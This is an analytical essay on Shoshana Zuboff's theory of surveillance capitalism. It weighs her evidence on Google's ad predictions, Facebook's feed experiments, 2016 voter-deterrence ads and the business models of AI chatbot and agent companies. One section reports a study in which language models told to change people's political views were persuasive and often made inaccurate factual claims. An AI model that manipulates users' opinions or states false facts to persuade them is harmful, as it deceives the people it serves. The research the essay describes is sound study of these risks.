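# Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism and what it says about the dangers of AI

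## How behavioral data becomes a prediction for sale

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order that claims private human experience as free raw material and uses it to predict and shape behavior for profit. Zuboff, a social scientist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has studied computers and power since the 1980s. She coined the term in 2014, according to the Harvard Gazette, and set out the full theory in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019).

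The theory concerns artificial intelligence because the companies Zuboff writes about, mainly Google and Facebook, use machine learning to make the predictions. Her evidence comes from patents, earnings calls, executives' speeches, and interviews with 52 data scientists from 19 companies, whom she promised anonymity. Much of her argument therefore rests on her reading of documents that companies wrote for other purposes.

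### The cycle, step by step

The cycle begins when someone uses a service and the company records what they do. In a web search, the company receives the words of the query and what Zuboff calls collateral data: how the person phrased and spelled the query, what they clicked on, how long they stayed and where they were. Some of this data improves the service. If thousands of people misspell a word and then click on results for the correct spelling, the search engine can learn to fix the mistake.

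Behavioral surplus is data about what people do, beyond what a company needs to run and improve the service they are using. The company feeds this surplus into machine intelligence, Zuboff's umbrella term for machine learning and related statistical methods, to make prediction products. These are calculations of what a person or group will do now, soon or later. Businesses buy them in behavioral futures markets, the first of which were online ad auctions.

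In Zuboff's theory, machine learning is the means of production, like the looms in a cotton mill, and predictions are the product sold, like the cloth. She rejects the saying that if a service is free, you are the product, because she sees users as the source of the raw material. She does not count them as customers, since they pay no price, or as workers, since they earn no wage and do not operate the machinery.

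By Zuboff's definition, a company that collects behavioral data with permission, and only to improve its product, is practicing ordinary capitalism rather than surveillance capitalism. In 2019 she placed Apple mostly in this category, partly because a company that sells devices is under less pressure to make money from data.

### Google, 2001 to 2004

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, initially opposed advertising. In a 1998 paper, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would favor advertisers over users. For its first few years, Google used its search logs only to improve search, an arrangement Zuboff calls the behavioral value reinvestment cycle. Users supplied data and got better results in return, but the cycle brought in no revenue.

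After the dot-com crash in April 2000, some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support. The founders told their small advertising team to find ways to make more money. A rival, Overture, was already auctioning places on its results pages. Google adopted this method but changed how it picked the winner. It gave the best position to the advertiser likely to pay the most in total, which it calculated by multiplying the price per click by its estimate of the chance that someone would click. That estimate was the original prediction product, and Google made it from logs that it had previously used only to improve search.

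Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, an increase of 3,590 percent, Zuboff reports in her 2019 New Labor Forum article, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*. (The book gives $3.5 billion for 2004 but the same percentage, which fits the lower figure.) She credits the rise to the discovery of behavioral surplus, but the revenue figures can't establish that. In the same years, Google's traffic was surging, it had a new auction format, and it began placing ads on other companies' websites, which brought in a million dollars a day by 2004. Better click estimates contributed to all of this, but no one can tell from the totals how much.

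Zuboff's best document from the period is "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising", a patent application that three Google computer scientists filed in 2003. It describes how to build a profile of a user from searches, pages viewed and other traces, and how to deduce attributes that the user has not supplied. The inventors note that profiles may be incomplete "because of privacy considerations", and they treat this as an obstacle for the invention to get around. The application is strong evidence of intent, but weaker evidence of what Google was running at the time, since a patent covers what its inventors want to protect, whether or not it is in use. One Google executive whom Zuboff quotes on click prediction spoke of using all the information the company had "about the query right then". Google's early advertising revenue may have come mostly from knowing about queries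 rather than about the people who typed them.

Zuboff calls Google's discoveries only incidentally related to advertising. She compares them to Henry Ford's mass production, which he first applied at scale to cars but which could be used to make other goods. Google, she argues, found that it could forecast behavior from data it already had and that businesses would pay for the forecasts. Advertisers happened to be the first buyers, but others could include insurers that price a policy on how the customer behaves. In an example from Zuboff's article, plumbers and restaurants might pay Amazon for what its Alexa speakers pick up about a household's habits. Still, by the book's count, targeted ads brought in 89 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2016, fifteen years after those discoveries.

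### What a better prediction earns

A small example, with invented numbers, shows why the click estimate is worth so much. Two advertisers want the same slot on a results page. Advertiser A bids $2 a click, and the company predicts that 1 percent of viewers will click on A's ad. Advertiser B bids only $1, but its predicted click rate is 3 percent. The expected revenue from a thousand views is the bid, times the predicted click rate, times 1,000:

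- A: $2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $20
- B: $1 × 0.03 × 1,000 = $30

A company that looked only at the bids would choose A and earn $20, while one that can predict clicks would choose B and earn $30 from the same page and visitors.

So far the company has needed to know only how each ad performs on average. Now suppose B's 3 percent is an average across two kinds of viewer. Half click on B's ad 5 percent of the time and the other half only 1 percent, while both kinds click on A's ad 1 percent of the time. If the company can tell the two kinds apart, it shows B's ad to the first half, earning 500 × 0.05 × $1 = $25, and A's ad to the rest, earning 500 × 0.01 × $2 = $10.

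| What the company can predict | Ad it shows | Revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it ranks by bid | A | $20 |
| Each ad's average click rate | B | $30 |
| Each ad's click rate for each kind of viewer | B to one half, A to the other | $35 |

The last $5 is what data about the viewers is worth here. It looks small, but over a billion views it comes to $5 million. Mistakes are costly too: if B's true click rate were 1 percent, the company would earn $10 from a slot that could have brought $20. (The example assumes that advertisers pay their full bids. Google's actual pricing was more complicated, and ads with a high predicted relevance sold at a lower price.)

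### Why the company keeps needing more data

The company needs far more data to sort viewers into two hundred kinds than into two. Zuboff describes this pressure as two imperatives. The extraction imperative is the need for volume, because predictions improve with more data. Once competitors have volume as well, the prediction imperative takes over, and companies also need variety. They extend collection from the screen into homes, cars and streets, and they gather more personal data about people's voices, faces, moods and personalities. Eventually, in her account, they find that the surest way to predict behavior is to influence it, which she calls economies of action.

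How far a company will go in collecting data depends on what each new kind of data costs and how much it improves prediction. Each further split of the audience will probably add less than the one before. But Zuboff puts the marginal cost of behavioral data collected online at zero, and if the cost is close to that, even a tiny improvement in prediction is worth having. Her imperatives are therefore most convincing where data is cheap, and less so where a company has to recover the cost of sensors, as in a car or a bedroom.

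In Barranco's 2020 interview *Shoshana Zuboff*, for the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia, Zuboff said that leaked Facebook documents showed the company's AI making six million predictions of human behavior every second. The number is genuine, but it came from *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, a post that Facebook's engineers published in May 2016 about the company's internal machine learning platform. The leak came two years later, when The Intercept reported on a confidential description of an advertising service in *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018). That report discusses the same platform but does not contain the figure.

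The difference matters because the six million includes more than forecasts sold to advertisers. Facebook's post lists ranking the News Feed, ordering search results and filtering out offensive content among its models' tasks. Fortune adds identifying people in photographs and detecting spam. A guess that a message is spam is a prediction in the statistical sense, but no advertiser is paying for it. So the figure gives a fair idea of the capacity of Facebook's prediction systems in 2016, but very little idea of how many forecasts of human behavior were for sale.

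### The puppet master and the puppet

Zuboff argues that a company's demand for data comes from how it earns its money, not from its technology: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." She is criticizing a habit of speech that makes business decisions sound like technical facts. In 2009, for example, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, answered a question about stored search histories by saying that search engines do retain this information for some time. Zuboff replies that nothing about a search engine requires this.

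Her best evidence for the claim is a comparison of two home systems. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech designed an "Aware Home" whose sensors would track its occupants' movements and even their medical conditions. All of the data was to stay on devices the occupants wore and controlled. By 2018, Google's Nest thermostat was using similar sensing to learn a household's habits, but it sent the data to Google's servers, under terms that allowed sharing with third parties.

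The Aware Home is good evidence that the technology leaves the choice open, but weaker evidence that economics always makes the choice, since it was a university project with no investors to satisfy. Zuboff also says that surveillance capitalism is unimaginable without digital technology, so the technology is part of the cause. Henrik Bang, in a *Book Review* of her work, thinks she is right to look for an economic cause but stops too soon, at Google. He traces the problem to a neoliberal ideology that had already led governments to manage people by monitoring and nudging them. If he is right, a different business model at Google would leave much of the problem in place.

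If the problem is the business model, a law can ban it without banning machine learning. Zuboff argues that breaking up Google would not help much on its own, because the result could be several smaller companies doing the same thing.

### Is the surplus really separate?

The theory depends on a distinction between data that improves a service and surplus data left over for other uses. In practice, the same data often serves both purposes. The record that someone searched for "knee pain" and clicked on the third result helps Google both rank results and choose an ad, so it is unclear which part of the record is surplus.

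Zuboff uses "surplus" in two senses. Sometimes it is a quantity, the data a company holds beyond what it needs to serve its users. Elsewhere in the book she defines it by use, as whatever data is "available for uses beyond service improvement". The quantity definition is hard to apply to the shared log, because using data does not deplete it. Zuboff writes that in Google's early days better search "used up" the value of the data, but Google could learn everything possible from a click and still keep the record of it.

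Defining surplus by use works better. The knee-pain record becomes surplus when Google uses it to sell ads, whatever else Google does with it. But nobody can identify surplus just by inspecting a database. They have to know what the company does with the data, which companies tend to keep secret. A company can also say that a relevant ad improves the service, as Google did when it began targeting ads. Defining surplus by quantity still works in some clear cases. When a company targets an ad by inferring a fact that the user chose to withhold, it is hard to argue that the search engine needed that fact.

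### Do advertisers buy predictions?

Zuboff told the journalist Julia Angwin that companies trade predictions of what people will do much as traders deal in pork belly or oil futures. This does not literally describe Google's ad auction, where advertisers bid for clicks and Google uses its forecast to decide who gets the slot. Advertisers do not receive the forecast, and they complained that Google's scoring of their ads was a black box. Where advertisers pay by the click, Google also bears most of the risk that a viewer will ignore the ad, because the advertiser then pays nothing and Google earns nothing from the slot.

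The service in the leaked Facebook document comes closer to her description. Under the name "loyalty prediction", Facebook offered to pick out, from its two billion users, millions of people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, so that an advertiser could reach them before they switched. The forecast determined which users the advertiser would pay to reach, although Facebook kept the names and, as The Intercept put it, was essentially renting out access to its users. Facebook denied that it used FBLearner Flow for marketing but confirmed that it used machine learning for ads. Tim Hwang, who then directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, told The Intercept that advertising had been about predicting behavior for decades, which suggests that buying predictions is less new than the precision of the predictions.

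So the term "prediction product" fits some services, but it only loosely describes the business that made Google rich, in which the company uses the forecast internally to set the value of something else. The incentive to gather data is the same in both cases. In the invented auction, whoever can make the forecast gets the increase from $20 to $35, even if no one ever buys the forecast.

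## Whether prediction gives companies power over behavior

In the invented auction, the company forecasts what viewers will do and picks an ad to match. Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies to go further and influence the behavior they have predicted, so that their forecasts come true more often. She calls this gain in accuracy economies of action. Her examples include placing a particular phrase in someone's Facebook feed, timing a "buy" button for the end of a run, when the runner's endorphins are high, and shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late.

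Some of these would make behavior much easier to predict than others. A driver whose engine won't start has little choice but to pay, so the insurer can be nearly certain of the money. A well-timed button only makes a purchase somewhat more likely, which can make behavior harder to predict. Suppose a nudge raises an ad's click rate from 3 to 5 percent. The company earns two-thirds more from the ad, but a prediction that a given viewer won't click is now right 95 percent of the time instead of 97. Weak influence raises revenue by bringing in more clicks, but the near-certainty that Zuboff describes requires strong influence.

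### Instrumentarian power

Zuboff quotes a research director at the advisory firm Gartner, who expected connected devices to let businesses compete on "guaranteed outcomes". She reasons that nobody can guarantee an outcome without the power to bring it about. She calls this instrumentarian power, which shapes behavior through connected devices and software, without violence or ideology.

In 2019 Zuboff distinguished this power over behavior from totalitarianism, because critics of Google and Facebook kept comparing the companies to Orwell's Big Brother. Totalitarian rulers used terror and wanted to remake what people believed. Surveillance capitalists, she writes, "have no interest in murder or the reformation of our souls". They don't mind what people think, so long as people do what a paying customer wants. Zuboff calls this radical indifference and traces it to B. F. Skinner's behaviorism,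 a school of psychology that studied observable behavior and set aside inner life. She replaces Big Brother with Big Other, her name for the network of sensors, software and devices that records behavior and acts on it.

Zuboff thinks instrumentarian power works mostly outside people's awareness, unlike terror, which people know they are living under, so asking them whether they feel manipulated is a poor test. A better test is to compare people who saw a message with similar people who didn't. Her examples also tend to combine three claims that are worth separating: that companies' models predict well, that targeting changes what people do, and that personal data is what makes a message persuasive. A model might predict almost perfectly that a loyal Democrat will vote for the Democrat without helping a Republican win that vote.

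### Facebook's news feed experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread from user to user. It hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014.

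People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and very slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups differed by one-fiftieth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is considered small. Hiding positive posts had a larger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by about 3 percent. That finding may have been more useful to Facebook, which earns more when people use the site more.

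Zuboff cites the experiment as a demonstration that Facebook can secretly manipulate emotions. Because Facebook assigned users at random, the experiment is good evidence of some influence, at least on the words people chose. But the software picked posts by counting emotional words, without using anyone's profile or predicting anyone's reaction. Facebook's influence came from its control of the feed, and it would have had the same influence without any behavioral surplus.

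The experiment does support Zuboff's complaint about consent. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Zuboff also cites Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players around real streets to catch virtual creatures. Its maker, Niantic Labs, began inside Google. She says restaurants, bars and shops paid Niantic to have the game steer players to their doors. This is closer to buying behavior than an ad auction is, because the businesses paid for people to turn up. But a shop can't learn from a visitor count how many of those people would have come anyway, and Zuboff cites no comparison that would show this. Niantic also didn't need to predict much about players to draw them to a café by placing a prize next to it.

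### The 2016 "deterrence" campaign

Zuboff's most detailed case is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), she argues that the campaign used Facebook's targeting tools to persuade Black citizens not to vote, and that surveillance capitalism thereby "tipped the scales for Trump".

Zuboff's main source is a 2020 investigation by the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, which obtained the Trump campaign's database on almost 200 million American voters. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted millions of them into eight audiences, one of which the campaign named "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist later said these were people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote". The audience included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Wisconsin, Black people made up 5.4 percent of the population but 17 percent of the deterrence audience.

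The database is strong evidence of the campaign's aims but weaker evidence of its actions. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reports that an aide who had handled the campaign's data said the material went unused. But Channel 4's reporters saw a document from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy working for the campaign, that recorded $55,000 spent on showing African Americans in Georgia a video of Hillary Clinton calling Black youths "super predators". The reporters could not establish how the campaign had targeted the deterrence audience on Facebook, because no complete public record of the ads exists. Zuboff writes that nearly six million versions of "these and similar ads" went to targeted citizens, but in Channel 4's account that figure covers all of the campaign's Facebook messages.

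Zuboff cites turnout as evidence of the deterrence campaign's effect on voters. *Why did Trump win?* (McElwee, Rhodes and colleagues, 2017), which used a commercial file of voting records, found that Black turnout fell between 2012 and 2016 by 5.3 percentage points in swing states and by 4.3 points elsewhere. If the other states show what would have happened without the campaign, then the campaign did not cause 4.3 points of the fall in swing states. The remaining point would be the combined effect of the ads and everything else that was different about swing states.

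Even that one point is a rough estimate. McElwee and colleagues counted any state with a margin under 10 points, so their group may not match the 16 states in the database. Voters' race in the file is mostly guessed from their names and neighborhoods. The decline in Black turnout also varied widely between states. It was more than 12 points in Michigan and Wisconsin but only 4 in Florida, a battleground that Trump won by 1.2 points. If deterrence ads explain the gap between swing states and the rest, it is odd that Black turnout fell slightly less in Florida than in the uncontested states.

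Much else changed between the 2012 and 2016 elections. Barack Obama, the first Black president, was no longer on the ballot. Wisconsin applied its photo ID law in a presidential election for the first time. Clinton never visited Wisconsin as the nominee, as CNN noted in 2020, and exit polls found strong dislike of both candidates. Russian operatives bought Facebook ads urging Black voters to boycott the election. Some of these changes probably mattered more in swing states. For instance, Obama's campaign would have put most of its effort there in 2012, so turnout had further to fall. Krishnan Guru-Murthy, who presented Channel 4's report, told CNN that the effect of the deterrence campaign was "impossible to measure".

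Zuboff also cites a Milwaukee precinct where the campaign had marked 636 people for deterrence. Only 206 of them, or 32 percent, voted, while turnout in the whole precinct was 56 percent. The ads may have worked, but the algorithm may equally have picked out people who were already unlikely to vote, in which case the low turnout reflects good prediction rather than influence.

McElwee and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every racial group had turned out at its 2012 rate. Clinton would have won the three states that decided the election, though barely in two of them. From their margins one can work out how much of the shift in turnout the ads would have had to cause in order to change each result:

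| State | Trump's lead in 2016 | Clinton's lead at 2012 turnout | Share of the shift needed to erase Trump's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | 12% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 58% |
| Wisconsin | 0.8 points | 0.1 points | 89% |

Clinton needed all three states, since she would have had 278 electoral votes under the estimate, and only 268 without Wisconsin's ten, two short of a majority. To have decided the election, the ads would therefore have had to cause about nine-tenths of the shift in Wisconsin. Part of that shift was a rise in white turnout, which ads discouraging Black voters can't explain. The ads could have hurt Clinton in ways these figures don't capture, for example by keeping home white liberals, whom the campaign also wanted to deter. But the turnout data is far from showing that the ads decided the election.

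### Testing political ads on voters

The best evidence that suppression ads work comes from Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. They had more than 10,000 Americans install an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and matched these people to official voting records. They then compared people who had seen suppression ads with people who hadn't, weighting the two groups to be alike on 35 characteristics. Turnout was 65.9 percent in the first group and 67.8 percent in the second, a gap of 1.86 points. For non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states, the gap was 17.3 points.

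The ads in the analysis all came from sponsors, some of them Russian, that had not reported their campaigning to federal authorities. The study therefore can't settle what effect the Trump campaign's own ads had, but it makes Zuboff's general claim more plausible.

I would be cautious about the size of the effect, however.

The advertisers chose who saw the ads, so the two groups may have differed in ways the weighting missed. The gap is also not statistically significant when the comparison is with people who saw no political ads, or with people who saw only other kinds. And 17 points is far more than the zero to four points that *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) gives as the usual effect of efforts to raise turnout, though discouraging people from voting may be easier than encouraging them. Kim and colleagues also equate their average effect to about 4.7 million lost votes.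 That is 1.86 percent of roughly 250 million American adults, so the figure seems to assume that every adult saw the ads.

Randomized experiments avoid the problem that people who see an ad may differ from those who don't, and they have found much smaller effects. In the 2020 election, an eight-month program showed pro-Biden and anti-Trump ads on social media to 2 million voters in five battleground states. It had no average effect on turnout. Biden supporters became 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote, and Trump supporters 0.3 points less likely. This difference held up when Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues reran the analysis in *A comment on "A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment"*. The 0.3-point drop is probably the cleanest available measure of how much social media ads can deter people from voting.

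*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and removed ads. The researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and hid political ads from a random subset of each group for six weeks before the same election. The 2025 working paper version reported no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates. Since the experiment removed both sides' ads at once, some effects may have canceled out. It also left the rest of the feed in place, including the content Facebook's ranking system selected.

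### Does personal data make AI persuasive?

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer objections, so it might make better use of what a company knows about someone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

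Other methods helped more, and most of what made these models persuasive was not tailored to the individual. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts were often wrong, however. Under that instruction, only 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

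The experiment doesn't rule out a larger role for personal data. The researchers gave the models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. A company with years of records of someone's searches and movements knows far more. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers measured opinions rather than actions. Kim and colleagues point to experiments on issue advocacy in which choosing the issue to suit the person made messages 70 percent more persuasive. Still, none of these studies shows that a detailed behavioral profile gives a chatbot unusual power over its user.

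One method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried does resemble an economy of action. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for open-source models, but only by about 0.6 for commercial ones. Prediction did produce influence here, but it relied mainly on records of how other people had responded to arguments. If companies gain power this way, it will come more from having many users than from having detailed data on each one.

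### Small effects in large populations

Zuboff's best reply to these small numbers is that companies act on whole populations. She quotes a drugstore chain's chief data scientist, who said that even if his company's behavioral prompts work on "just five percent of people", those people have done something they otherwise wouldn't have.

In an experiment on voter turnout on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook divided 61 million users at random into three groups. One saw a reminder to vote, another saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had voted, and the third saw no reminder. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) estimates that the experiment produced 340,000 additional votes. That is only about 0.6 percent of the users involved, but it is more than enough to decide a close election. One seat in Vermont's House of Representatives was decided by a single vote that year.

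The same arithmetic gives less support to the 2016 case. If all 3.5 million Black Americans in the deterrence audience had seen the ads and responded as Trump supporters did to the 2020 ads, the campaign would have kept about 10,500 people from voting across 16 states. Trump's combined lead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin was about 78,000 votes.

Scale therefore helps Zuboff's argument most when the platform itself tries to influence people. An advertiser has to pay for each person it reaches, and its opponents can buy ads too. Facebook could reach 61 million people in a day at almost no cost, and it added 340,000 votes without predicting how any user would behave. Prediction would matter if the company wanted to help one side, because it could show the reminder only to that side's likely supporters. Facebook ran more turnout experiments in 2012 and said it had again chosen users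 at random, which voters could not have checked from their own feeds.

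## Whether chatbots and AI agents are the same business

Zuboff now applies her theory to AI as a whole. In Nagovitch's *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher* (2025), a December interview in the Spanish newspaper El País, she said that AI is "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand" and that it still rests on theft. She repeated the charge of theft in a July essay for the same paper, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (2026). She had hoped to publish a book about AI in 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. Profile Books lists an untitled book by her for March 2027, and its description covers surveillance capitalism and democracy but does not mention AI.

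Readers do not yet have the full argument for this claim. The claim is easier to test in parts, because an AI company could collect data the way Zuboff describes without forecasting anyone's behavior, or forecast behavior without selling the forecasts.

### Published text and private chats

Much of the data used to train language models is text that companies copied from the web. People who accuse AI companies of theft often mean this copying, but the text fits the definition of behavioral surplus badly. A model trained on an article about knee surgery learns from what the article says about knees, and it would learn the same things if nobody knew who wrote it. The writer also wasn't using the AI company's services, so there is no service against which to measure a surplus. Writers may have good reason to say that a company stole their work, but their complaint is about copying rather than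 surveillance.

Some web text is more personal, such as old forum posts about illnesses and even private records that hackers have published. Zuboff's phrase "private human experience" describes this material much better than it describes an encyclopedia article.

Logs of chatbot conversations are even closer to what Zuboff has in mind. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. (Amazon's written policies don't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.) Anthropic was the last to adopt this default. Until September 2025, it trained only on chats from users who had opted in. It now keeps chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out of training. The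 researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta. Most of the policies date from May 2025, and companies revise them often.

Chats can also reveal more than searches do. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and that they got it from injecting drugs.

Still, a company that uses chats only to improve its chatbot is doing roughly what Google did with its search logs before it began targeting ads. Zuboff counts that as ordinary capitalism if the company has permission. A default setting that many users never notice is weak permission, but a company that relies on it to improve its product still isn't selling predictions about its users.

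Two practices use people's data for more than improving the service it came from. Companies use free users' chats to improve models that they also sell to other customers, such as law firms and software companies. Some companies also train AI on data from their older businesses. Microsoft uses data from its Bing search engine and from people's interactions with ads, while Meta uses posts and photos. When someone shares a photo with friends and Meta uses it to build an AI model, the photo is surplus by any reading of Zuboff's definition.

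### Predicting words and predicting people

A language model predicts text, whereas Zuboff's prediction products forecast what people will do. To take invented figures, a model given the words "My knee has hurt for" might assign a probability of 30 percent to "weeks", 20 percent to "days" and smaller ones to thousands of other words. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities describe how similar text tends to continue.

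A prediction product would be something like a forecast that a particular user has a 4 percent chance of buying a knee brace by Friday. A company needs a reason to make that forecast, and to make it well, it needs records that connect what people said to what they later did. Chatbot users want a finished answer, and nobody pays for the word probabilities the model calculates to produce it. In Zuboff's comparison with a cotton mill, machine learning is the loom. A chatbot company still uses machine learning, but to produce answers instead of predictions about its users.

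However, the same model can make forecasts about people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer survey questions as each person would. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. A regular chatbot user may soon type more text than a two-hour interview produces. Survey answers are easier to forecast than purchases, but the experiment suggests that chat logs would be good raw material for a company that wanted to predict people.

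OpenAI already uses conversations with ChatGPT to choose ads. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), its ad system draws on the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, on their wider use of ChatGPT. Most campaigns either charge by the click or use "outcome-optimized bidding", in which the advertiser names a result, such as a sale, and the system looks for people likely to produce it. Advertisers can also install software on their websites that reports what visitors do there to OpenAI. OpenAI can then connect a conversation to a purchase, as the knee-brace forecast requires.

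OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see private conversations and that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the launch, OpenAI also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers. The promises about conversations and data matter for privacy, but they don't separate ChatGPT's ads from the business Zuboff describes, since Google also kept its users' data to itself. The promise about answers is more important for her theory, because a chatbot that shaped its advice to help an ad succeed would be practicing economies of action.

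### Where the money comes from

OpenAI is the most useful company to examine because it sells subscriptions, business services and ads. Its annualized revenue, which scales up revenue from a short period to a full year, was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that ads were running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Ads therefore bring in about 4 to 6 percent of the total.

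OpenAI gets more than half of its revenue from business customers, including those who pay to build on its models, according to the research firm Sacra. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* cites a lower CNBC figure of about 40 percent. Most of the rest presumably comes from consumer subscriptions.

| Company | Share of revenue from ads | Largest other sources |
|---|---|---|
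| Meta (2025) | About 98% | Headsets and other products |
| Alphabet, Google's parent (2025) | About 73% | Cloud computing, subscriptions and devices |
| OpenAI (late 2026) | About 4–6% | Business customers and consumer subscriptions |
| Anthropic (2026) | None | Business customers, at about 80% |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from their annual results. Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue has fallen from 89 percent in 2016, but ads still pay for most of what Google does. Google also shows ads with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The summaries had 2 billion monthly users, according to a 2025 CNBC report cited by Shahghasemi (2026). Shahghasemi uses Zuboff's theory to argue that the consolidation of AI information systems is a political problem as well as a commercial one.

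Meta has connected chatbots to advertising most directly. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), it announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, to target ads. Even with that exception, Meta is adding a new source of behavioral data to its existing business, as Zuboff's theory would lead one to expect of a company that depends on advertising.

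Anthropic is the hardest of the four to fit into the theory. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and has no ad business. According to The Daily Upside, the company says many conversations with Claude, its chatbot, are "deeply personal" and that ads would feel "incongruous" there.

A policy like this can change. Google's founders opposed advertising until their investors grew impatient, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in May 2024, less than two years before ChatGPT began showing them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term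 benefit, which doesn't clearly rule out ads.

OpenAI expects its own balance to shift. It told investors that ad revenue would grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). That would be about $36 per user per year. Even the Cyber Monday rate comes to less than $3 for each of today's just over a billion weekly users, so OpenAI would have to earn at least twelve times as much from each user. It could show more ads or charge more for them, but it would also have a strong incentive to learn more about its users and predict them better. The forecast may be too optimistic, since OpenAI will probably miss the 2026 figure. Its ads reached a rate of $1 billion a year only at the end of August.

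Zuboff's claim therefore describes Meta and Google well. It is premature for OpenAI, though it could become true, and it does not currently describe how Anthropic makes its money.

### Agents with access to everything

Personal agents make it harder to say how much data a service needs. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. The broadcaster CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half.

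An agent that answers someone's email has to read it, and almost anything it learns about their plans, friends or finances could help it do the job. If surplus means data beyond what the service needs, an agent produces hardly any, however much it collects. Altman has said he looks forward to a model that knows all of a user's contacts, what the user is doing and what the user cares about. Guy Holder, a commentator on LinkedIn, called this a naked statement of how central surveillance capitalism is to OpenAI. But a good human assistant would know these things too, and an agent would need them even if the user were its only customer.

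Agents also have to predict behavior in Zuboff's sense. To book a flight without asking, an agent has to estimate which flight its user would have chosen. The user benefits from this prediction, and Dots users also pay for it, since OpenAI offers Dots to subscribers at $20 a month and above. Muse belongs to Meta, which earns nearly all of its money from advertisers. *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal* (Dans, 2026) argues that the race to build personal assistants may be a way to rebuild finely targeted advertising. Meta's use of AI chats makes this plausible, but it doesn't show what Meta does with the data Muse handles.

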